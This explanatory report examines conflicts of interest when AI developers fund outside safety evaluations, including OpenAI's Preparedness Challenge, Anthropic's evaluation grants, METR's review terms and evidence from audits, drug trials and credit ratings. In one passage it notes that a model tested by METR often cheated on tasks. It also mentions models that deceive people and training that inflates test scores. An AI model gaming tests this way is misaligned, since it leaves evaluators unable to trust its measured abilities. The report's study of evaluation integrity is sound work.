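# Conflicts of interest when frontier AI developers fund outside safety evaluations

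## How developers support outside safety tests, and where conflicts arise

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They test their models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and many also invite outsiders to do so. A third-party evaluation is a test of a model, or of a developer's safety practices, that people outside the developer design or run. These people may work for a non-profit, a specialist firm, a university or a government institute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the whole field has only a few hundred full-time staff.

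Many outside evaluators get money, computing credits or early access from the company whose model they are testing. Much of the testing could not happen without this support, but it also gives evaluators something to lose if the company dislikes their results.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation gives a model set tasks and scores the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main kinds. In the cheapest, the model answers a bank of questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by human experts. In an agent evaluation, the tester gives the model tools and a longer job, such as finding a "flag" inside a target computer system. In red teaming, experts try to get harmful help out of the model or break its safeguards. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task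 with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute, a government body, starts with automated tests that take a few days. If the results look worrying, it moves on to more expensive tests that can take several weeks.

A test score depends heavily on the tester's choices. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability in which the UK institute raised the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have made the model look weaker and safer. When METR (2026), a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length, in human working hours, of software tasks the model could complete half the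 time. The model often cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 if it counted cheating as success, and 71 if it excluded those attempts. METR called none of these figures robust. Testers can honestly disagree about how to handle such cases, but a wish to please the developer can also influence their choices without anyone faking a number.

Most readers learn the test results from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025), for example, reports how well the model refuses requests for hateful content or illicit advice. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which the company writes and someone else should check. The cards often give little detail about outside testing. Many mention third-party evaluators only in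 general terms, and Google DeepMind frequently refers to outside assessment without naming the assessors, so readers cannot ask them what they did.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where the researcher Rumman Chowdhury complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Without outside testers, a developer racing to launch a product also judges whether it is too risky to launch. The AI Security Institute adds that outsiders can check a company's claims and find weaknesses its own staff missed, and that repeated testing keeps governments aware of what is coming. OpenAI says joint work with British and American government testers has improved the security of its products, which is some evidence of a practical benefit, though it comes from the company itself. The institute does not certify systems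 as safe, because it considered the science too young for an outside test to give confident assurance of safety.

### What developers give

Developers support outside evaluators in several ways, only some of which involve cash. A grant pays for a project, usually one that the evaluator proposed. Anthropic's 2024 evaluation funding initiative and the prizes in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Challenge made this kind of support visible. A contract pays for work that both sides have specified. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Even without such outcome-contingent payment, an assessor may still hope for a further contract.

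API credits are prepaid use of a developer's models, which the developer gives instead of cash. (An API is the interface through which other people's software sends requests to a model.) Credits may be worth more than a modest grant to an evaluator who needs millions of model calls, but the evaluator has less control over them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls for the grant's whole term, but provider credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

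Developers can give evaluators free access to a model before its public release, as OpenAI did through *Early access for safety testing*, a call for applications from safety researchers. Evaluators don't receive money this way, but an organisation that exists to examine the newest models can hardly do without early access. Developers also contribute staff time, which is easy to overlook. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI staff had to write a setup guide and update the company's answers to a METR questionnaire on risk.

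The prospect of a job at the developer can also create a conflict of interest, though it never appears in a contract. Evaluation groups and developers compete for the same scarce people, and developers pay far more. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. A young evaluator may reasonably expect to apply, in a year or two, to the company whose model they are now testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction.

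### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is a situation in which an evaluator's money, career or relationships could sway their judgement, whether or not they do. Research institutions have long made this distinction. MIT's 2017 policy on conflicts of interest in research covers the possibility of bias and calls for full and prompt disclosure. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has its grant assessors declare their interests and then decides whether each one is an actual conflict, a perceived conflict or no conflict. Declaring an interest is not an admission of bias, and proving bias would take further evidence, such as evaluators paid by a developer reporting milder findings than unpaid evaluators who test the same model.

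*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes financial conflicts, which disclosure and recusal can manage, from political and ideological ones, which are harder to identify and contain. Refusing developers' money does not by itself make an evaluator neutral, since one that depends on donations from people who fear AI has its own reason to find danger.

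### Building a test and running it

A developer can pay someone to build a test, or to run a test on a particular model and report the result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes how a test is built. The builder works out how a harm could occur and turns that into questions a test can answer, then develops the tasks, the method for drawing out the model's abilities, and the criteria for judging them.

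A developer-funded test builder might leave out a risk that would embarrass the developer, or set the threshold for "dangerous" so high that no current model reaches it. But if the builder publishes the test, others can look for these flaws, try the test on rival models and discard it if it is poor.

Running a test is more exposed to conflicts of interest, because the evaluator is judging a named product, often shortly before launch, while the client waits for the result. The evaluator decides how hard to push the model, how to score doubtful cases and how strongly to word the conclusion. Each of these decisions has commercial consequences for the company that will decide about access next time. Outsiders may be unable to repeat the work, because the evaluator may have used a version of the model that the public never gets. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators "may face implicit pressure"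 to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. They offer this as a plausible reading of the incentives and do not document a case.

Building a test and running it can be hard to separate. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result may require close knowledge of how the test was developed, and that some methods need trial and error on one specific model. Someone who builds a test that way needs as much access to the model as someone running the finished test, and becomes just as dependent on the developer.

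Evaluators can also help build a test without having much control over it. In a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes that Adan and colleagues examined, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that groups with authority over a test's design but not over the resources to run it were never more than partly independent. This is less surprising because their scheme counts the ability to sustain the work as part of independence. The finding is still a reason not to treat co-authorship as a sign of control.

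### The five points of control

Five decisions can bias an evaluation: who pays, who picks the evaluator, who sets the scope, who grants access and who controls publication. One party need not control all five.

Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. METR is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from frontier companies' employees, though it uses a significant quantity of free tokens. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as their counterparts in established industries are. METR still needs access from developers even though it doesn't take their money, and Barnes wrote that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Apollo's position has merit because a field that depends on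 donations may never grow large enough for the work.

The developer usually decides whether to have an outside evaluator and which one to use. If OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, its safety framework commits it to work with third parties "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that framework 25% for its provision on having third parties replicate evaluations.

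The scope of an evaluation determines what the evaluator may examine. When preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if a malicious user trained it further. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. This was sensible because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to run them. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments, but they were still judging experiments that OpenAI had run.

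Evaluators' access varies in which version of the model they get, how long they have it, and what they are told about it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning, which is generous by the field's standards. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and that pre-release access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. The most extensive arrangement is embedded assessment, in which outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

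OpenAI also had some control over what METR published about the same evaluation. Its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. The two sides understood informally that the review was for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The public knows about this conflict of interest because METR disclosed it, and there is no sign that it biased the evaluation.

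### The dilemma

Thurnherr and colleagues explain why excluding developers from safety testing does not work. Developers do have a conflict of interest when they build, run or interpret tests of their own products, and third parties that depend on steady demand from those developers have a reason to produce favourable assessments. But much of the expertise and data that a good test requires is inside the companies, and there is a decent argument that the companies should bear most of the cost, since they stand to gain most from advanced AI. The memo compares four ways of getting a test built.

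| Who builds the test | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to classified data | Expensive; does not help other evaluators to grow |
| A government institute with outside experts under contract | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified data | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties on grants from governments or companies | More evaluators, replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
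| The developer | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

The memo's table doesn't list conflict of interest as a drawback of grants, although a grant from a developer plainly creates one. Its recommendations vary with the risk. It would leave tests of whether a model gives detailed bioweapon instructions to government, since they may need classified data and deep access to the model. For tests of hacking misuse that need no special access, it recommends that public bodies fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify. Verifiability, meaning whether and how quickly a public body would notice that a test did not work, matters most when the test's builder has a conflict of interest.

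The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessments complement internal work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It also concedes that in highly specialised or classified fields, developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

Public funding solves the problem of developers paying their evaluators, but other problems remain. Brundage and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than any non-profit evaluator. It still needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release, and when its red team attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries it used.

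## OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge and Anthropic's evaluation funding

OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered to pay outsiders to help with safety testing. OpenAI ran its Preparedness Challenge, a competition for ideas about how people might misuse its models, from late October to the end of December 2023. Anthropic opened a programme in July 2024 to fund new evaluations. Because this work comes before anyone tests a particular model for release, participants were under less pressure than an evaluator such as METR. But the companies still chose which dangers to pay people to study and what to do with the work afterwards.

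### The Preparedness Challenge

OpenAI announced the competition and a new team, also called Preparedness, to forecast catastrophic risks from its models and protect against them. Aleksander Madry led the team, which started with four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; individualised persuasion; and autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. OpenAI wanted the competition to find "less obvious areas of concern" and to "build the team".

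On the entry form, OpenAI asked people to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to its Whisper (transcription), Voice (text-to-speech), GPT-4V and DALL·E 3 models, and to come up with the "most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse". OpenAI's example was an attacker who uses GPT-4 and the speech models to trick workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware, and then shuts down the power grid.

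The entry form allowed one answer of up to 20 words, another of up to 100 words, and a link to a PDF of at most three pages. OpenAI then asked entrants to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team and to write two more answers, of up to 300 and 150 words. This second part looks a lot like a job application. OpenAI accepted entries until 31 December 2023, promised to "publish novel ideas and entries", and said it would look for recruits among the top contenders.

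Up to ten entrants could each win $25,000 in API credits, so the competition could cost OpenAI at most $250,000. The technology news site Dataconomy (2023) reported a "$25,000 prize" and the potential for a job. The credits help a researcher keep studying OpenAI's models but are of little use for comparing them with a rival's or hiring an assistant.

The question was also limited to misuse by malicious people, though entrants could choose any kind of misuse, including kinds outside the team's four categories. Entrants who thought the greater danger was an accident, or a model acting on its own goals, had no obvious place to say so.

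### Winners, and what OpenAI published

OpenAI received hundreds of submissions to its Preparedness Challenge, in half a dozen languages. Its staff graded them on technical rigour, clarity, uniqueness and the scale of the potential damage. OpenAI wrote that the best entries included a proof of concept and showed what the attacker gained over doing the same thing without AI. The second criterion is a good one because many dangerous schemes would work equally well with a search engine.

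OpenAI announced ten winners but named nine, and said the list was partial. Claudia Biancotti's entry (OpenAI's page spells the name "Bianccotti") was about causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country. Joel Hypolite's was about causing plane crashes by accessing radio frequencies, and Zhenzhen Zhang's was about interfering with a patient's medical dosage. Others covered blackmail, ransom attacks on computers, and reverse-engineering classified information.

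OpenAI published one line for each named winner. None of the full entries appears to be public, despite the promise. There is good reason to hold some back, because a three-page plan for disrupting flight paths, with a proof of concept, could help someone carry it out. The reason is weaker for an entry on financial crises or privacy, where OpenAI could have described the risk without the method.

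OpenAI wrote that the exercise "helped us surface new types of risk" and would improve its testing and safeguards, but it did not identify any resulting test. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI turned the winning ideas into evaluations.

Roughly 70% of entrants emphasised that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising others online or influencing politics. None of the nine published titles mentions radicalisation, polarisation or political influence. This may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI judged entries on uniqueness and an idea that most entrants share can't score well on that. But the list of winners is a poor guide to what most worried the entrants as a group. To its credit, OpenAI published the 70% figure and added that it was already conducting its own studies of persuasion.

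OpenAI's page on the winners doesn't mention any hires. At least one winner, Chris Cundy, went on to work elsewhere. His staff biography at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists the prize. His entry was about identifying private information that people discuss or release in public settings.

### Anthropic's call for new evaluations

Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* said that good safety tests were hard to make and that demand for them was outpacing supply. It invited outside organisations to propose tests in three areas.

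Anthropic's first priority was tests tied to its AI Safety Levels, the tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the company's own set of rules for handling dangerous models. A model reaches a level when it has certain capabilities, and Anthropic must then apply that level's safety and security measures. The company wanted tests of hacking, CBRN weapons, autonomous action, other threats to national security, social manipulation, and misalignment, where a model has learned dangerous goals and may deceive people in pursuit of them. For hacking, it suggested challenges whose solutions nobody had posted online. For CBRN weapons, it asked applicants to focus on the steps where a would-be attacker gets stuck, since help with the easy steps adds little danger.

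Another area was advanced capabilities and safety more generally. Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge even graduate students. It also wanted tests of whether a filter can separate harmful answers from legitimate ones on the same subject. Other requests included tests in more languages and studies of social effects such as users' dependence on AI.

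The last area was tools for building evaluations. Many experts in biology or security can't write code, so Anthropic offered to fund software that would let them build evaluations without coding. It also wanted datasets for checking how reliably one AI model grades another, and networks of volunteers for human uplift studies. It hoped to run these studies regularly with thousands of participants.

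Anthropic reviewed proposals on a rolling basis and offered selected applicants direct contact with staff from its Frontier Red Team, Finetuning, and Trust & Safety teams, who could "help shape your evaluations for maximum impact". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024), the company had hired a full-time coordinator and might invest in or acquire the most promising projects.

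The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* quotes further terms from the application page. A successful applicant would first build a pilot "over a few weeks". If the pilot went well, Anthropic would pay for a larger version or sign a letter of intent to "purchase the final product". According to the page, the arrangement would also let applicants distribute or sell their tests to others, including governments and researchers.

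Paying in stages like this is normal in commissioning, and it saves money on projects that don't work. It also lets the funder see early how its own model performs. Anthropic advised applicants to write one to five tasks, run a model on them and read the transcripts before going further. If the model is Claude, the company could know whether a test is likely to embarrass it before deciding whether to pay for the rest. The published terms don't make payment depend on Claude's score, so this isn't strictly an outcome-contingent payment. But Anthropic decides whether a pilot has succeeded and has published no criteria for that decision.

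### Missing grantees and amounts

Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the organisations it funded or the amounts it paid, and its announcement gave no budget. Without this information, the public cannot tell how many tests the programme produced or whether it favoured some kinds of risk over others.

The missing list also makes system cards harder to interpret. When a card reports a score on an outside organisation's test, readers can't tell whether this programme paid for the test unless Anthropic or the organisation discloses it.

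Other funders of similar work publish more. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, disclosed a grant of $2,937,000 to Stanford University for a benchmark of AI agents' hacking abilities and named Percy Liang as the project's leader. That grant is nearly twelve times the maximum value of all the prizes in OpenAI's competition. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of grants totaling more than $5 million from a pooled fund, and describes their projects. One is a California Institute of Technology project on detecting biological threats, so a sensitive subject doesn't always require a grantee to stay anonymous. Some of Anthropic's grantees may have had reasons to stay anonymous, but the company could still have published a total and the number of grants in each area.

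### Who controlled each programme

The two programmes look different when compared on the five points of control.

| Decision | OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge | Anthropic's evaluation initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI, in API credits worth up to $250,000 in all | Anthropic, in amounts it has not published |
| Who picks the evaluator | OpenAI, on four stated criteria | Anthropic, on a rolling basis; design principles published, but no scoring system |
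| Who sets the scope | OpenAI sets the question; entrants choose the misuse | Anthropic sets the priorities; applicants propose tests and its staff advise |
| Who grants access | OpenAI, through credits for winners; no special access to models promised | Anthropic, through contact with its staff; no special access to models promised |
| Who controls publication | OpenAI chooses which entries to publish | Test builders may distribute or sell their tests; no stated rule on results |

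OpenAI had more control, but this probably did less harm than the table suggests. Entrants submitted ideas, and most had no continuing relationship with the company to protect. The grading also discouraged flattery, because entrants scored higher for describing more damaging misuse. The weakness was that OpenAI alone decided, after the competition, which ideas to publish and which to act on.

Anthropic gave outsiders more freedom than OpenAI did, particularly over distribution, but its grantees also had more to lose. A small organisation that had finished a pilot might need the next payment to keep its staff, and would know that Anthropic was also a possible buyer or investor. It might avoid a test design it expected Anthropic to dislike, even if nobody asked it to.

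### Terms the announcements left out

Neither announcement settled who would own the work. OpenAI did not explain whether an entrant kept the rights to a winning idea. On its application page, Anthropic allowed builders to distribute and sell their tests, but it also raised the possibility of buying the finished product. Much depends on whether "purchase" means a licence to use the test or ownership of it. Under a licence, the builder could still offer the test to Google DeepMind, but if Anthropic owned the test, it could prevent anyone else from running it. The Stack asked Anthropic whether it meant to absorb the successful projects or encourage a wider market, and had received no answer when it published.

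The announcements also did not address unfavourable results. This matters more for Anthropic's programme, because people who build a test have to try it on real models. A grantee could easily discover during development that Claude gives dangerous help with some task, months before Anthropic publishes anything about it. It would be reasonable to let Anthropic fix the problem first and to keep weapon instructions out of any report. But the grantee would still need to know in advance whether it could eventually publish the finding, and the announcement did not cover this.

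OpenAI's competition covered only its own models, although many of the winning ideas would presumably apply to competitors' models too. Anthropic did not commit to having the tests it funded run on other companies' models, but it recommended that applicants follow a common technical standard, either METR's or Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. This was a practical step towards sharing, because a test in a common format is much easier to run on a rival's model.

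In their announcements, neither company asked applicants to declare financial interests or promised to keep staff with a stake in the outcome out of the selection process. OpenAI was openly recruiting from the people it was judging. This did little damage in a competition for ideas, but it would be much more serious if the same people were evaluating a model before launch.

### Criticism in 2024

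Within days of Anthropic's announcement, SiliconANGLE pointed out that an AI company has a commercial reason to establish new benchmarks, because it can use them to show that its models are better than others. It also warned that researchers might be "forced to accept" ideas of AI safety they disagreed with, since Anthropic wanted tests to match its own safety levels.

The commercial objection applies to some tests more than others. A developer can use a hard science benchmark to advertise its model, and Anthropic was asking for many science questions. But no company wants to advertise that its model is the best at designing pathogens. On tests of dangerous abilities, developers are tempted to make their models look weak, and Anthropic would gain from a test that Claude fails.

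The complaint about definitions has some merit. Anthropic's principles for a good evaluation included relevance to the capabilities in its third and fourth safety levels, or to human-expert performance, so a researcher who thought the levels were badly drawn would have had trouble writing a fundable proposal to show it. But "forced" is too strong, since nobody had to apply and two of the three areas went beyond the safety levels. Anthropic's request for work on misalignment and social harms was also broader than one a company would make if it only wanted flattering results.

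The Stack found it unclear how other companies and researchers would get the tools that Anthropic had promised would "benefit the whole ecosystem". Some coverage was less careful about the programme's independence. BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) described it as paying for benchmarks "capable of independent evaluation" of AI models, including Claude, whereas Anthropic had used the weaker term "third-party".

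### Are funded tests shared tools?

Anthropic's best answer to its critics is that everyone can benefit from a test once it exists. Suppose the company pays a security firm to write 200 hacking challenges. Who paid the firm has no effect on whether a model finds the hidden flag in each one. A government institute can run the same challenges on Claude and on a competitor's model. A test can be sound even if its funder chose the subject, and the field may be better off with a developer-funded test than with none.

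This argument is convincing up to a point, but it depends on other people being able to get the test and run it. A funder can make that easier by publicly identifying the tests it supports and the groups connected with them. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* names the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether models could help with dangerous virology. It connects the test with the biosecurity group SecureBio and discloses support through the AI Safety Fund, so an institute that wanted to use the test would know whom to ask. The institute could not ask for a test from Anthropic's programme unless it already knew that the test existed.

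Anthropic also specified how hard the tests should be. It asked for tests on which a high score would convince experts that a model could cause a major incident. Such tests are useful for avoiding false alarms, but less useful for showing that a model is safe, because a model might fail a very hard test and still be able to help a moderately skilled attacker. To rule out danger, a tester needs an easier test, on which failure would convince experts that the model couldn't help much. A company that must adopt expensive safeguards when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to prefer the harder test. Anthropic also had an innocent reason to ask for hard tests, because many older ones had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another. A set of tests for deciding on safeguards should include both hard and easier tests.

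A developer that funds a good test can still undermine its value by training a model on it. For example, a model might refuse 700 of a test's 1,000 harmful requests. If the developer then trains it on those requests, it might refuse 980 of them, but only 740 of 1,000 new requests of the same kind, up from 700. The published score would rise by 28 percentage points, while the refusal rate outside the test would rise by only four. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because the test questions may end up in a large collection of training data by accident.

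Anthropic knew about this problem and told applicants to keep tests out of training data where possible. But it also offered them advice from its Finetuning staff, who adjust models after their initial training. These staff know a lot about how models behave, so their advice is useful, but giving it may let people who train Claude see how a test works before it is finished. The announcement did not describe a firewall between the advice and the training. Even if nobody at Anthropic copies any questions, knowing the format early gives the company an advantage over competitors. Similar worries came up later over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded.

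A developer that wanted to look good on tests of dangerous abilities would try to lower its model's score. It could train the model to refuse the kinds of request in the test, although an attacker might get the same help by asking differently. It could also stop using the test after a bad result. Anthropic writes in its guidance that in most cases where models had scored highly on a safety test, experts decided that the score was "not sufficient to worry them". The experts may well have been right, because early tests often leave out the hardest part of a real attack. But a conflict of interest could do the most damage at this point, since the company can save itself trouble by concluding that the test was at fault. A developer can guard against this by stating in writing, before it sees any scores, what result would lead it to act. If it later abandons the test, outsiders can compare its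 reasons with what it wrote.

A funder's decision to drop a test matters less if the builder can keep offering it to others. The distribution rights in Anthropic's application terms would help, unless the company had bought the test outright. The builder would still need money for new tasks, because a test must get harder as models improve. If Anthropic is the only customer and loses interest, the test may disappear even though nobody suppressed it.

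Anthropic addressed some of the gaps in its 2024 announcement with a later programme, which offered $5 million in 2026 for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. The company promised grantees money, model access and technical support, and said they would "work fully independently" and publish open-source tests that any developer could use. So the budget is public, and Anthropic can't keep the finished tests to itself. But the company still chose the subject, selects the grantees and published its own guidance on what makes a good test. Applications closed on 21 September, and Anthropic was to tell applicants by 5 October whether they could submit full proposals, so the programme has no results to judge yet.

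Publishing an evaluation in full lets every developer train on the questions. The evaluation's builder can reduce this problem by publishing the method and some sample questions while keeping the rest private. Someone other than the developer that paid for the private questions should then hold them and run them on each company's models.

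## Whether payment by the tested company changes findings

An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a financial reason to judge the client's model leniently. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how strong that reason can be.

Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects three more years of work, worth $1.5 million in total. If publishing an adverse report would lower the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, the expected cost to the evaluator is $450,000. If a softened report has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the evaluator $2 million in lost clients and donations, the expected cost of softening is $200,000. The evaluator would therefore expect to be $250,000 better off by softening the report.

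| Situation | Cost of an adverse report | Expected penalty for softening | Result of softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides renewal; 10% chance of detection | $450,000 | $200,000 | Gain of $250,000 |
| Developer decides renewal; 30% chance of detection | $450,000 | $600,000 | Loss of $150,000 |
| Someone else decides renewal; 10% chance of detection | $0 | $200,000 | Loss of $200,000 |

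Softening findings is no longer profitable once the chance of detection passes 22.5%. Giving the renewal decision to someone with no preference for good news removes the incentive to soften findings, even if the chance of detection stays at 10%. A reform that only halved the effect of an adverse report on renewal might not be enough, because the report would still cost the evaluator $225,000, slightly more than the expected penalty for softening it.

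The $2 million is the least certain figure. If an evaluator had only $1 million to lose, a 30% chance of detection would make the expected penalty $300,000, and softening the report would still be profitable. In some markets, clients prefer lenient evaluators, so a reputation for leniency brings in business. Most evaluators probably never make this calculation, and many would not soften a report for any amount of money. But clients tend to renew the contracts of evaluators who please them, so leniency can spread even if nobody intends to be dishonest.

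### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years running and could lose its licence for a false report, but the regulator gave the reports only a cursory look because it considered them unreliable.

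The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
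- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, on unannounced visits soon after the audit.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took new measurements at some plants under the old system so the researchers could check the accuracy of the ordinary audits. For particulates, the fine dust from boiler stacks, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

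Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They presumably did so because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

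The experiment can't show how much of this came from ending plants' direct payment of auditors, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A plant could outbid the higher fee with a bribe if there were no repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would do little without random assignment, because an auditor looking for its next job would still gain from being known as lenient.

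Two weaker clues concern the separate parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, although the plants had stopped paying their auditors a year earlier. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their plants. These clues suggest that detection and rewards for accuracy matter in their own right, but neither comes from random assignment, and Duflo and colleagues treat the second as tentative.

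Some false reporting also continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

### Drug and device trials

Medicine has far more data, but its studies of sponsorship have a weaker design because nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random. Researchers instead compare company-funded trials with other trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, combines 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials those papers covered at more than 8,000.

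Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored trials did.

Sloppy methods don't explain the difference. Cochrane found that sponsored trials did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, such as how they allocated patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Checking only whether a trial was well run would therefore miss the problem. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies, though only six papers measured this.

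There is much less evidence on harms, which are the nearest equivalent to a finding about AI safety. Four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with no difference. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for whether products worked, low for overall conclusions and very low for harms.

Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation, which is that a company that knows its drug well may pay only for trials it expects to succeed. Comparing reviews of the same drugs partly avoids this problem. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, an article about a vacuum treatment for wounds, cites a comparison in which industry-supported reviews reached more favourable conclusions than Cochrane reviews of the same drugs.

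Whether a company is the only funder may also affect findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with other funders as well. But the trials companies fund alone may differ in kind from those they seek partners for, and both figures are high partly because people are more likely to cite successful trials. Adding a charity to an AI developer's evaluation contract may not remove the developer's influence.

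### Credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies mainly used an issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond chose and paid the agency whose rating investors relied on. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a developer hiring an evaluator and citing its report in a system card.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency, one that produced ratings for clients and one that monitored those ratings internally. The monitoring team judged collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of loans) more accurately, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at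 stake.

The second result is particularly useful because a general difference in method would not obviously grow with the amount of business. It is also consistent with the calculation about evaluators, since an evaluator with a larger contract has more to lose by reporting honestly. Still, neither study is an experiment, and the clients with the most business to offer may differ in other ways.

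In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required the rating agencies to collect payment upfront. This stops a client from withholding the current fee after seeing a bad rating, but it doesn't stop the client from taking later contracts elsewhere. All of the $450,000 in the calculation came from future contracts.

### How bias enters without fraud

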